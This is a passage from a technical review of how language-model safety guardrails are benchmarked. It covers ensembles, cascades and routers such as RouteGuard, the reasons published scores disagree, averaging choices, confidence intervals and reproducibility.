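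Four classifiers can form 15 groups, counting single members, and the group that scores best on a test set probably owes part of its score to luck. If all 15 were 85% accurate and their results on 1,000 items varied independently, the winner would appear about two points better than it is. The real inflation is smaller because groups that share members have results that vary together. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) combines four ways of prompting one model and tries every possible vote on the test set, but it rightly labels the best result an oracle, meaning a ceiling that no real system could count on reaching. One weighting scheme in that paper gives a member with accuracy *a* a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), so a member that is 90% accurate (weight 2.2) outvotes two that are 70% accurate (0.85 each). If *a* is measured on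 the test set, the weights depend on the test labels, which can also inflate the ensemble's score.

Wang and colleagues define two measures that suit ensembles: the extra delay a guardrail adds to the average response and the increase in peak GPU memory. When an ensemble's members run in parallel, the delay is that of the slowest member, but the computation and memory they use add up. Oblakov and colleagues measured a median latency of 14 milliseconds for their 0.6-billion-parameter guardrail and 72 for an 8-billion-parameter one, so five small models in parallel could easily finish before the larger one.

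One fair way to compare an ensemble with a single model is to choose a model that needs about as much memory. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on harmful German tweets, in which nine models, chosen so that their errors would differ, decide each label by majority vote. A compact voter takes 5 to 10 gigabytes of GPU memory, so nine loaded together would take 45 to 90. A 128-billion-parameter model, also in the candidate pool, takes about as much (70 to 85). Comparing the nine with this large model would show whether they are a good use of the memory, while comparing them with one compact voter would show only that nine are better than one.

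### Cascades and routers that save money

Cascades have a different aim from votes. A vote spends more to get a better verdict, while a cascade tries to get nearly the same verdict as its strongest member for less. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, gives the cost condition. If the quick check costs *c*₁, the slow one costs *c*₂, and the cascade passes on a share *p* of cases, its average cost is *c*₁ + *pc*₂. That is less than *c*₂ as long as

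$$p < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

In one task, the quick check costs 6% as much as the slow one, so the cascade costs less than running the slow check on every case if the quick check sends fewer than 94% of cases to the slow one.

The first stage of a cascade can be slower than the second. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) runs a gatekeeper on an ordinary processor for every message and passes the uncertain ones to a model on a specialised chip. The gatekeeper takes 38.9 milliseconds on average and the second model 21.8. Unless sending a message to the chip adds at least 17 milliseconds, running the second model on everything would be faster than the cascade. The evaluator should therefore always time the stronger model on its own.

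Accuracy needs the same check. When one of the two modes in *CT0* is much stronger than the other, the cascade scores between them. It trails the better mode by 2.0 points on reviewing risky agent behaviour, 8.3 on judging the results of security tests, and 14.2 on detecting refusals.

A cascade's worst failure is a confident mistake at the first stage, because later stages can't correct it. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built GuardChain, which runs keyword patterns, then a word-counting classifier, then a small neural model called Mamba-130M. On familiar data, the errors of one word-counting classifier and Mamba overlapped by only 23%, and the middle stage settled 80% of prompts. On five sources of attacks left out of training, the word-counting stage confidently passed 72% of attacks, a failure that the low overlap on familiar data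 did not predict.

On the held-out sources, sending 20% of inputs to Mamba raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. This compares the cascade only with its weaker member, and a fair test would also compare it with Mamba run on every prompt. The test set is 97% attacks, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.98. The figures also can't all describe one configuration, because if 72% of attacks pass at an early stage, recall is at most 28% and F1 at most 0.44, below the reported 0.573. Majhi and colleagues tested five variants of the pipeline, which may explain the mismatch.

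Researchers often show the potential of routing by calculating what a perfect router would achieve. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for two sizes of Llama Guard 3 on WildGuard's test data. The 1-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.670 and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.709. A perfect router, which uses the large model only where it is right and the small one is wrong, would score 0.815 and call the large model on 5.3% of items.

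But a perfect router needs the labels to choose between models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that any rule that outputs one of its members' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, where β is the share of items that every member gets wrong. The perfect router reaches that ceiling, and real routers fall short of it. Lee and colleagues trained a router to identify the items worth sending to the large model, and its F1 averaged 0.50 over six datasets, compared with 0.35 when using the small model's own uncertainty. Uncertainty is a weak guide because it may be high on items that the large model also gets wrong.

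They also recomputed all their results after discovering that they had given the small model its input in the wrong format. Such a mistake can make a router look more useful than it is, because the small model makes more errors that the large one can fix.

The best example of how to test a cascade comes from another field. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined models that check text for false or unsupported statements. They compared each ensemble with its best single member, reported cost and delay, and calculated confidence intervals for the differences. Voting beat the best member on two of five tasks and lost to it on three. A cascade beat the best member by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three tasks. To check that the cascade's confidence scores mattered, they also passed on the same number of messages at random. They had first chosen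 the cascade's settings on the test items, so they repeated the test with settings chosen on four fifths of the data and scored on the rest, which lowered the result by at most 0.52 points. They still chose the members and their order on the full sample, which could favour the ensemble slightly.

### RouteGuard: 11 points or 0.2

Mo and colleagues introduced RouteGuard together with GuardZoo, the relabelled benchmark described in an earlier section. They argue that a single model struggles to learn very different rules, such as what counts as hate speech and what an AI agent may do without permission. RouteGuard therefore has five small experts, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, social risks and non-violent misconduct. Each is a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model trained to label only the violations in its own field.

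RouteGuard uses a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model as a router, which selects the experts that should check each conversation. It then reports every violation that those experts find. If the router classifies a conversation as safe, no expert checks it, so the experts can clear a conversation that the router flagged but can't flag one that it passed. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the router is as large as the single model that RouteGuard is compared with.

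Mo and colleagues trained on 80% of the conversations from seven of GuardZoo's sources and tested on the other 20%. They measured F1 for unsafe conversations, and used macro and micro F1 to measure how well each system identifies the 15 categories of violation. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, while micro F1 is calculated from all the category decisions pooled together.

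| | Unsafe F1 | Macro category F1 | Micro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, as shipped | 80.23 | 26.63 | 37.50 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 91.26 | 70.54 | 71.84 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.48 | 70.99 | 72.21 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, fine-tuned | 89.81 | 62.65 | 69.83 |
| RouteGuard-0.6B | 88.67 | 67.76 | 70.58 |

RouteGuard-8B scores 11.25 points higher on unsafe F1 than Qwen3Guard-8B as shipped, but training that single model on the same data as RouteGuard-8B reduces the gap to 0.22 points. The as-shipped category scores are even less informative, because Qwen3Guard was built for a different list of categories.

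The remaining lead of 0.22 points is too small to count as evidence. The two systems' accuracies differ by 0.2 points, or about ten of the roughly 5,160 conversations in the test set. If the systems disagreed on 5% of the test set, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.6 points in either direction. Mo and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They acknowledge that fine-tuned single models remain strong at separating safe from unsafe conversations and that RouteGuard's main advantage is in identifying categories. At the smallest size, the single model is 1.1 points better at the safe-or-unsafe decision, while RouteGuard is 5.1 points better on macro category F1.

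The case for RouteGuard is stronger on the two sources that they kept out of training, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data. All the single models in this table had the same fine-tuning:

| | Accuracy | Unsafe F1 | Macro category F1 | Micro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.45 | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 83.88 | 65.64 | 24.52 | 44.25 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 84.77 | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
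| RouteGuard-8B | 87.09 | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

RouteGuard leads the single model it was built from by 29 points of unsafe F1, which suggests that its design kept something that ordinary fine-tuning lost. Its lead over the best single model, Llama Guard 3, is again only 0.2 points. Its clearest advantage over Llama Guard 3 is in micro category F1, where it leads by 6.6 points. Naming the right category matters to an operator who handles each kind of violation differently, for instance by sending a user who mentions self-harm to a helpline, but it adds little for a gate that only blocks or passes. The category scores cover only conversations that are actually unsafe, so they don't measure over-blocking.

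RouteGuard's accuracy is 2.3 points higher than Llama Guard's, although their F1 scores are almost equal. The published figures imply that Llama Guard caught about 140 more unsafe conversations in the held-out set of 6,663, while RouteGuard raised about 300 fewer false alarms. The two are therefore at different operating points, and only a comparison at the same false-positive rate would show which is better at blocking.

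That table also omits the guardrails as shipped, before fine-tuning. Qwen3Guard-8B as shipped scored between 68.8 and 82.8 on these two datasets' original labels, depending on the dataset and mode. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the table's because GuardZoo uses new labels. Fine-tuning may have made the single model worse, so an operator would want to know whether the shipped version beats RouteGuard.

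Another experiment helps show whether specialisation improves results. Mo and colleagues replaced the experts with five models of the same size, each trained on all the categories, which is a good control because it keeps the number of models fixed. With a 4-billion-parameter router, the specialists did better on the category scores. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, a version that consulted two of the generalists was slightly ahead on macro F1.

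They also compared individual experts with single models in each field. The small agent-safety expert scored 94.4 in its field, while an 8-billion-parameter single model scored 83.1. The single model scored 3.6 points higher on social risks, and the gap in the other three fields was at most 2.3 points. So specialisation helps a great deal with agent safety, whose rules resemble the others least. But agent safety is only one of 15 categories, so an 11-point gain there adds only 0.75 points to the macro average.

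RouteGuard can also cover a new kind of threat without full retraining, by adding an expert and updating the router. In a test that introduced the five fields one after another, single models lost much of what they had learned, and RouteGuard kept more of it. But the comparison wasn't equal, because for each update RouteGuard's router trained on a 20% sample from all the fields so far, while the single models trained only on the new field. Mixing the same sample into the single models' training would show how much of the advantage comes from the design.

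Mo and colleagues don't report latency or compute use. RouteGuard-8B runs an 8-billion-parameter model on every message and adds at least one expert whenever the router flags a possible violation, so it needs at least as much compute as the single 8-billion-parameter model. RouteGuard-4B nearly matches it, with an unsafe F1 of 91.45, but so does a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-4B on its own, at 91.38.

### A comparison protocol

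1. **Define one task.** Write down what counts as positive, and use test labels that follow that rule. If the ensemble covers injections and toxicity, report each separately.
2. **Record the training data.** List every source that any member, combiner or router learned from. Remove test items that appear in any of them, and keep at least one whole source out of training.
3. **Choose the rivals.** Include the ensemble's best member, picked on validation data, and a single model fine-tuned on all of the ensemble's training data with the same tuning effort. If the ensemble costs more, add a larger single model of about the same cost. Put as-shipped guardrails in a separate table.
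4. **Freeze the ensemble.** Choose its members, weights and escalation rule on validation data. Decide there, too, what happens when a member returns no verdict.
5. **Match the false-positive rate.** Set each complete system to the same rate, such as 1%, on benign validation text. Report the rate that each one actually has on the test set, for ordinary and hard-benign text. If a system has a fixed operating point, match the others to it.
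6. **Run everything on the same items** and save every member's verdict on each. Report recall at the matched rate, and F1 for the share of attacks the operator expects.
7. **Measure the overlap.** Report the share of attacks that all members miss, and the correlation of errors on attacks and on benign text separately. A high share of joint misses means that a better combination rule won't help much.
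8. **Test the combining step.** Replace a router's choices with random ones, or have a cascade pass on the same number of messages at random. If the score stays the same, the routing has contributed nothing.
9. **Report the cost.** Give the median delay, the delay for the slowest 5% of messages, peak memory and the price per thousand messages. Add up models that run in sequence and take the slowest of those that run in parallel.
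10. **Calculate a paired bootstrap interval.** Draw a random sample of test items with replacement, as large as the test set, and calculate the difference between the two systems on that same sample. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Pairing matters because both systems find many of the same items hard. If the range includes zero, the test hasn't shown that the ensemble is better, and the operator should choose the cheaper system.

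## Why do published scores for the same guardrail differ?

Papers report an F1 of 70.8, 64.1 or 43.5 for WildGuard on ToxicChat, all for the same 7-billion-parameter model. The evaluations differ in ways that a benchmark's name doesn't show, but the published numbers are sometimes enough to work out why the scores differ.

### Six papers, three measurements

Each cell gives F1 on ToxicChat, then on OpenAI Moderation. A dash means that the paper has no such figure.

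| Source | Llama Guard 3-8B | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WildGuard*, 2024 | – | 70.8 / 72.1 | – | – |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025 | 53.8 / 79.5 | 70.8 / 72.1 | 68.9 / 68.8 | 82.8 / 81.3 |
| Wang and Li, 2025 | 53.8 / 79.5 | 70.8 / 72.1 | 68.9 / 68.8 | 82.8 / 81.3 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026 | – | 70.8 / 72.1 | 68.9 / 68.8 | – |
| *YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026 | 48.4 / 79.0 | 64.1 / 72.3 | 63.7 / 68.1 | 81.3 / 81.1 |
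| Oblakov and colleagues, 2026 | 29.9 / 79.0 | 43.5 / 72.7 | 58 / – | – |

(The strict column for Oblakov and colleagues is an inference. Their score for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation, 66.1, is close to the Qwen team's strict figure of 66.5 and far from the loose one of 77.6.)

Four of the six papers report identical scores for WildGuard, probably because three of them reuse the figures from *WildGuard*, the paper that introduced the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* matches those figures to the decimal point on nine benchmarks, and the next two papers repeat the same digits. The six papers therefore contain only three separate measurements of WildGuard, which agree closely on OpenAI Moderation but differ by 27 points on ToxicChat.

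### Which ToxicChat?

The name ToxicChat may refer to test sets of different sizes in different papers. Inan and colleagues describe it as 10,000 samples, which is the whole collection. Oblakov and colleagues scored guardrails on the 5,083 rows of the test half, but checked all 10,166 rows of the toxicchat0124 release for overlap with their training data. *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a guardrail for specialist fields, lists a test set of 2,853 prompts.

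The smallest number, 2,853, probably leaves out the messages that nobody read. Lin and colleagues labelled 4,668 messages as non-toxic without human review because Perspective API gave them very low scores. That leaves about 5,500 messages with human labels, and half of those is about 2,750, which is close to 2,853.

This could explain why the scores in *YuFeng-XGuard* are lower than the Qwen team's. Suppose the Qwen team used the 2,853 prompts and Alibaba's researchers used all 5,083. The extra 2,230 messages all count as benign, so they can add false positives but no true positives. Since F1 is 2TP divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of toxic ones, the extra false positives needed to produce the lower score are

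$$x = 2\,TP\left(\frac{1}{F_{\text{full}}}-\frac{1}{F_{\text{part}}}\right).$$

If 7.1% of its messages are toxic, the test half has about 361 toxic messages, so a classifier can have at most 361 true positives. At most 107 extra false positives, or 4.8% of the added messages, would then explain the gap between WildGuard's scores. The equivalent rate is at most 6.7% for Llama Guard 3, and for Qwen3Guard at most 3.8% in strict mode and 0.7% in loose mode. These rates are all believable, and Qwen3Guard's is higher in strict mode, as expected. A difference in prompts or software would probably have changed the OpenAI Moderation scores too, but those agree to within 0.7 points. The subset is therefore the most likely cause, although neither paper confirms it.

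The same explanation can't account for the much lower scores that Oblakov and colleagues obtained, because adding benign messages doesn't change recall. Their F1 for Qwen3Guard-8B and another score they publish for it on ToxicChat imply that it caught about 55% of the toxic messages. The Qwen team reports an F1 of 82.8 for loose mode, which requires a recall of at least 70.6% even with no false alarms. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode does, so its recall must be at least as high.

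So something else must differ. A revised release of the labels probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because it would have to change a large share of the toxic labels. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that when a rival scores surprisingly low, the cause may be their adapter, the code that formats the rival's input and reads its output. But their adapters for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave normal results on OpenAI Moderation, which suggests that the cause is specific to how their software handles ToxicChat. Nobody outside the team can check this, because the evaluation code is private.

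### When the name hides a different test

A guardrail can appear to have a large lead over another when their scores come from different papers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists scores of 64.2 for WildGuard and 70.5 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot responses with safety labels. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports 92.6 and 90.9 for the same two guardrails. The differences of 20 to 28 points between the papers suggest that the two teams used different items or different rules for turning the labels into "safe" and "unsafe".

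Wang and Li report 95.4 on SafeRLHF for their guardrail, OpenGuardrails, and compare it with the lower set of scores for its rivals. If they tested it on the version that Alibaba used, most of its 25-point lead over Qwen3Guard comes from the difference in test data. That would also affect their headline comparison, where OpenGuardrails' average lead over Qwen3Guard-8B on four response benchmarks falls from 8.0 points to 2.3 without SafeRLHF.

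Sometimes a score copied from an earlier paper could not have been obtained on the test set it is listed under. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) describe a small guardrail developed at Apple. They note that their version of HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts. With no safe items, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is always 1, as it is for their own models. But the best earlier result in their comparison has an AUPRC of 0.90, so it must come from a version of HarmBench that includes safe items.

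### Labels, prompts and the precision of the weights

A guardrail's score on ToxicChat can depend on which of the dataset's two labels, toxicity or jailbreaking, the evaluator counts as positive. It can also depend on whether the guardrail judges the user's message or the response. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail that looks up a written policy, found that some ToxicChat entries have an empty response. A system that judges whether the response does harm will classify such an entry as safe, even if the user's message is toxic and labeled as such.

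When Inan and colleagues tested the first Llama Guard on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, they replaced the usual list of categories in its prompt with a short description of each benchmark's own categories. An evaluator who keeps the default list tests the guardrail on its own rules against labels based on someone else's. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things, and results tables seldom show which test was used.

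Minor details of the prompt have smaller effects. In their main tests of chatbot replies, Oblakov and colleagues gave their guardrail an empty user message, then the reply formatted as a second user message. Labelling the reply as an assistant message instead lowered the F1 averaged over both classes from 0.807 to 0.799 on one English dataset. They warn that anyone who leaves out the empty message is testing a different configuration.

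Models with the same name can have different weights. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Wang and Li compressed a 14-billion-parameter model to what they describe as 3.3 billion parameters and report that it kept more than 98% of its benchmark accuracy. A 2% loss on an average F1 of 87.1 would be 1.7 points, which is more than many of the leads in guardrail papers. Each score should therefore be published with the exact file of weights used and its numerical precision.

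### Three ways to average

Most papers summarise several benchmarks in one number, and the way they do it can decide which guardrail wins. This invented example has a large test set with 5,000 attacks and a small one with 50:

| | Guardrail X | Guardrail Y |
|---|---|---|
| Large set: TP, FP, FN | 4,500, 500, 500 | 4,400, 600, 600 |
| F1, large set | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Small set: TP, FP, FN | 30, 20, 20 | 40, 10, 10 |
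| F1, small set | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the two F1 scores | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Pooled F1, from the added counts | 0.897 | 0.879 |

Pooling a dataset of 50 attacks with one of 5,000 makes the smaller one almost irrelevant to the score. Taking the plain mean of the two datasets' scores gives them equal influence, so a handful of verdicts on the 50 attacks can move the result by several points. Pooling suits an operator whose traffic has the same mix as the combined data, which is rare. The plain mean is better when each dataset represents a separate problem and none is tiny.

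Yu and colleagues use both approaches in one paper, weighting categories by their number of test items within their own benchmark but counting every dataset equally when they average across benchmarks. Their 8-billion-parameter model scores higher than their 4-billion-parameter one on their own benchmark (89.77 to 89.43) but has a lower mean over six prompt datasets (77.05 to 78.16).

The term "macro F1" adds to the confusion. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, it means the average over seven benchmarks of F1 for the harmful class. Oblakov and colleagues use it for the average of the safe-class and unsafe-class scores on one set of items. They report three F1 figures in all:

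| Name | What it measures | Disguised requests | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| macro-F1 | Average of F1 for "safe" and F1 for "unsafe" | 0.866 | 0.821 |
| harm-F1 | F1 for "unsafe" alone | 0.852 | 0.671 |
| combined-F1 | The same formula as harm-F1, calculated by a second evaluation program | 0.853 | 0.756 |

The three scores nearly agree on the disguised requests, 43% of which are harmful. Only 61 of the 945 replies are harmful, and there macro-F1 is 15 points higher than unsafe-class F1. The guardrail correctly passed 846 of the 884 safe replies, so its F1 for "safe" is very high and raises the macro-F1 average. A reader who compared one paper's macro-F1 with another's unsafe-class F1 could mistake this gap for a difference in quality.

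Oblakov and colleagues rank 35 guardrails by another measure, the geometric mean of 19 scores, one for each group of benchmarks. Each score combines recall with the share of benign items the guardrail lets through. The geometric mean is the 19th root of the product of the scores, so a single score near zero pulls the result towards zero. WildGuard has no result on one of the datasets, so they left that dataset out and arrived at 0.62. If they had counted the missing result as zero, WildGuard's overall score would also have been zero.

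### Choosing what to average

Wang and Li follow the Qwen team's method but leave out HarmBench, averaging six English prompt benchmarks instead of seven. OpenGuardrails scores 87.1 on those six, higher than Qwen3Guard-8B in either strict mode (83.9) or loose mode (84.3). The Qwen team's headline average uses the better mode's score on each benchmark, and calculated that way, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 88.3, higher than OpenGuardrails. Wang and Li's comparison is more realistic for an operator, who has to pick one mode in advance.

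Leaving out HarmBench may have helped OpenGuardrails. Qwen3Guard's two modes have F1 scores of 100.0 and 98.5 on that benchmark, and OpenGuardrails would need about 81.5 to stay level with Qwen3Guard's loose mode over all seven benchmarks. In tests by Oblakov and colleagues, OpenGuardrails scored 0.82 on the HarmBench group, compared with 0.95 for Qwen3Guard-8B. However, that group also includes responses and uses a different measure, so the 0.82 can't be used as the missing F1 score.

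Leaving out a rival's better setting has a similar effect. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists Qwen3Guard only in strict mode and reports that the larger HaloGuard model beats the strongest competitor on ToxicChat by 8.9 points. The Qwen team had already published a loose-mode score of 82.8, which would have cut that lead to 1.7 points. Evaluators can avoid suspicion by naming the benchmarks, modes and averaging rule before running any tests, and by publishing every individual score.

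### How much could be chance?

Even two perfectly matched evaluations would give different scores if their test items were different random samples of the same traffic. Fomin's detector, for example, was right on 93 of the 116 prompts in deepset's test split, an accuracy of 80.2%. The Wilson interval gives a range for the accuracy over all prompts of that kind:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

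Here *p̂* is the measured accuracy, *n* is the number of items, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 72% to 86%. Another guardrail that scored 75% or 85% on a different set of 116 prompts might be equally accurate.

An evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for F1 from F\*, the share of correct alarms among all items that are attacks or raised an alarm. Unlike F1, F\* is a simple proportion, so the evaluator can calculate a Wilson interval for it and convert both ends with F1 = 2F\*/(1 + F\*). On the 945 chatbot replies, the guardrail tested by Oblakov and colleagues had 50 true positives, 38 false positives and 11 false negatives. That gives an F\* of 50/99 and an F1 of 0.671, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.75. Only 99 of the replies affect the score, because F1 ignores safe replies that raise no alarm. For WildGuard's 70.8 on ToxicChat, the same method gives a margin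 of three to four points either way.

The bootstrap from the comparison protocol is more flexible because it also works for a single guardrail and for any score. For an average over several benchmarks, it should resample within each benchmark to keep each benchmark's size fixed.

The 2,756 harmful items among the disguised requests come from only 345 original prompts, each disguised in about eight ways. A guardrail that misses one version may well miss the others, so treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Drawing all versions of a prompt together solves this.

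Even a wide interval can show that two error rates differ. Oblakov and colleagues kept a small set of replies unused until their model was final, and the guardrail wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies in it. The interval for that rate is 45% to 67%, far above the 4% measured on the replies they had used during development.

Scores also vary between training runs of the same guardrail. Oblakov and colleagues trained theirs three times with different random seeds, and its harm-F1 on disguised requests averaged 0.844, with a standard deviation of 0.011. They released the first version, which scored 0.852, and trained the other two later, so they did not pick it for its score. If a developer trained five versions with that much variation and published the best, its score would on average be about 0.013 above the mean. Anyone who retrained it from the published recipe would probably get a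 lower score.

### Comparing verdicts item by item

When two guardrails judge the same items, a paired test can detect smaller differences than two separate intervals can. McNemar's test ignores the items that both get right or both get wrong. If guardrail X alone is right on *b* items and Y alone is right on *c*, the test calculates

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and treats a result above 3.84 as unlikely to be chance, at the usual 5% level.

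Suppose guardrail X is right on 900 of 1,000 items and guardrail Y on 880. McNemar's test takes the items where their verdicts differ, squares the gap between the number X got right and the number Y got right, and divides by the number of those items. If they differ on 40 items, with X right on 30 and Y on 10, the result is 20²/40 = 10, which is strong evidence that X is more accurate. If they differ on 160 items, with X right on 90 and Y on 70, the result is 20²/160 = 2.5, which isn't strong evidence. Both cases produce the same two accuracies, so readers can't tell from a results table which one applies. The test requires each guardrail's verdict on each item.

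McNemar's test compares accuracy, but a guardrail with higher accuracy than another can have lower F1, so evaluators can use the paired bootstrap to compare F1. They should also allow for the number of comparisons. If they compared a guardrail with 34 others that were equally good, testing each at the 5% level, they would wrongly find one or two of them different on average.

Two runs of the same guardrail can also get similar overall scores while disagreeing on individual items. Oblakov and colleagues used two evaluation programs on disguised requests and got almost the same F1 from both, but one counted 475 false positives and 354 misses, and the other counted 500 and 339. The two programs must therefore have disagreed on at least 40 items. A confidence interval for how the score would vary on new items doesn't describe this variation, because both runs used the same items.

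### Results that nobody can rerun

Outsiders can't explain some differences because the necessary data or code is private. Oblakov and colleagues released their model's weights and a short piece of code that reproduces its result on one English dataset, but not their own test sets or evaluation programs. Outsiders therefore can't check the model's best results, which are on Russian text.

Lakera keeps the contents of PINT, its prompt-injection benchmark, private so that developers can't train on them. This is a good reason, since public test sets do end up in training data. But outsiders then can't inspect the labels or learn why a detector failed, and Lakera sells one of the detectors ranked on the benchmark. An independent body could hold such a test set instead, or Lakera could let auditors relabel a random sample.

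A closed commercial detector can score differently on the same public test data because the vendor can retrain it or move its threshold without changing its name. Google regularly retrains Perspective API, yet Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues found that many toxicity researchers had compared new scores with ones taken from older papers (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). When they used a newer version of the API to rescore the language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, the models' toxicity ranking changed.

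Perspective API shuts down at the end of 2026, and after that nobody will be able to reproduce results that depend on it unless someone saved the scores. ToxicChat will remain usable because its labels are stored in the dataset, but nobody will be able to repeat the filtering step that produced almost half of them.

### Making a score repeatable

The easiest and most useful fix is for evaluators to name the dataset's release and split, state how many items are positive, and publish a checksum. A checksum is a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. A description such as "ToxicChat, January 2024 release, test half, 5,083 rows" would have made much of the investigation above unnecessary. A checksum also works for private data, since it shows that two scores came from the same file without revealing the contents. Developers who create their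 own split can make it reproducible with a hash, as in *HaloGuard 1.0*.

Releasing every verdict and score helps more than releasing an average, because readers can then run paired tests, apply another averaging rule, recalculate F1 for the share of attacks in their own traffic, and see which items a guardrail failed to judge. In the 35-guardrail comparison, 81 of 1,540 combinations of guardrail and dataset have incomplete data, and in the worst case a quarter of the items are missing. If the prompts are too harmful or private to publish, publishing an identifier for each item is enough.

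The software should also be kept the same between tests. On the same attacks, Oblakov and colleagues got a recall of 0.802 with one set-up and 0.806 with another. They attribute the difference to how each program ran the model. A developer can record the version of every program, the precision of the weights and the complete prompt, or package them all in a container (a file that holds the software and its settings).

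Knowing the threshold a paper used can help readers explain results that otherwise look contradictory. When Ilin and colleagues trained their classifier further on synthetic examples, its F1 on ToxicChat fell from 0.686 to 0.572, but its AUPRC rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The classifier had become better at ranking toxic messages above harmless ones, so F1 probably fell because the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Someone who saw only F1 would reject the new version, but it might be better than the old one if the threshold were reset on validation data.
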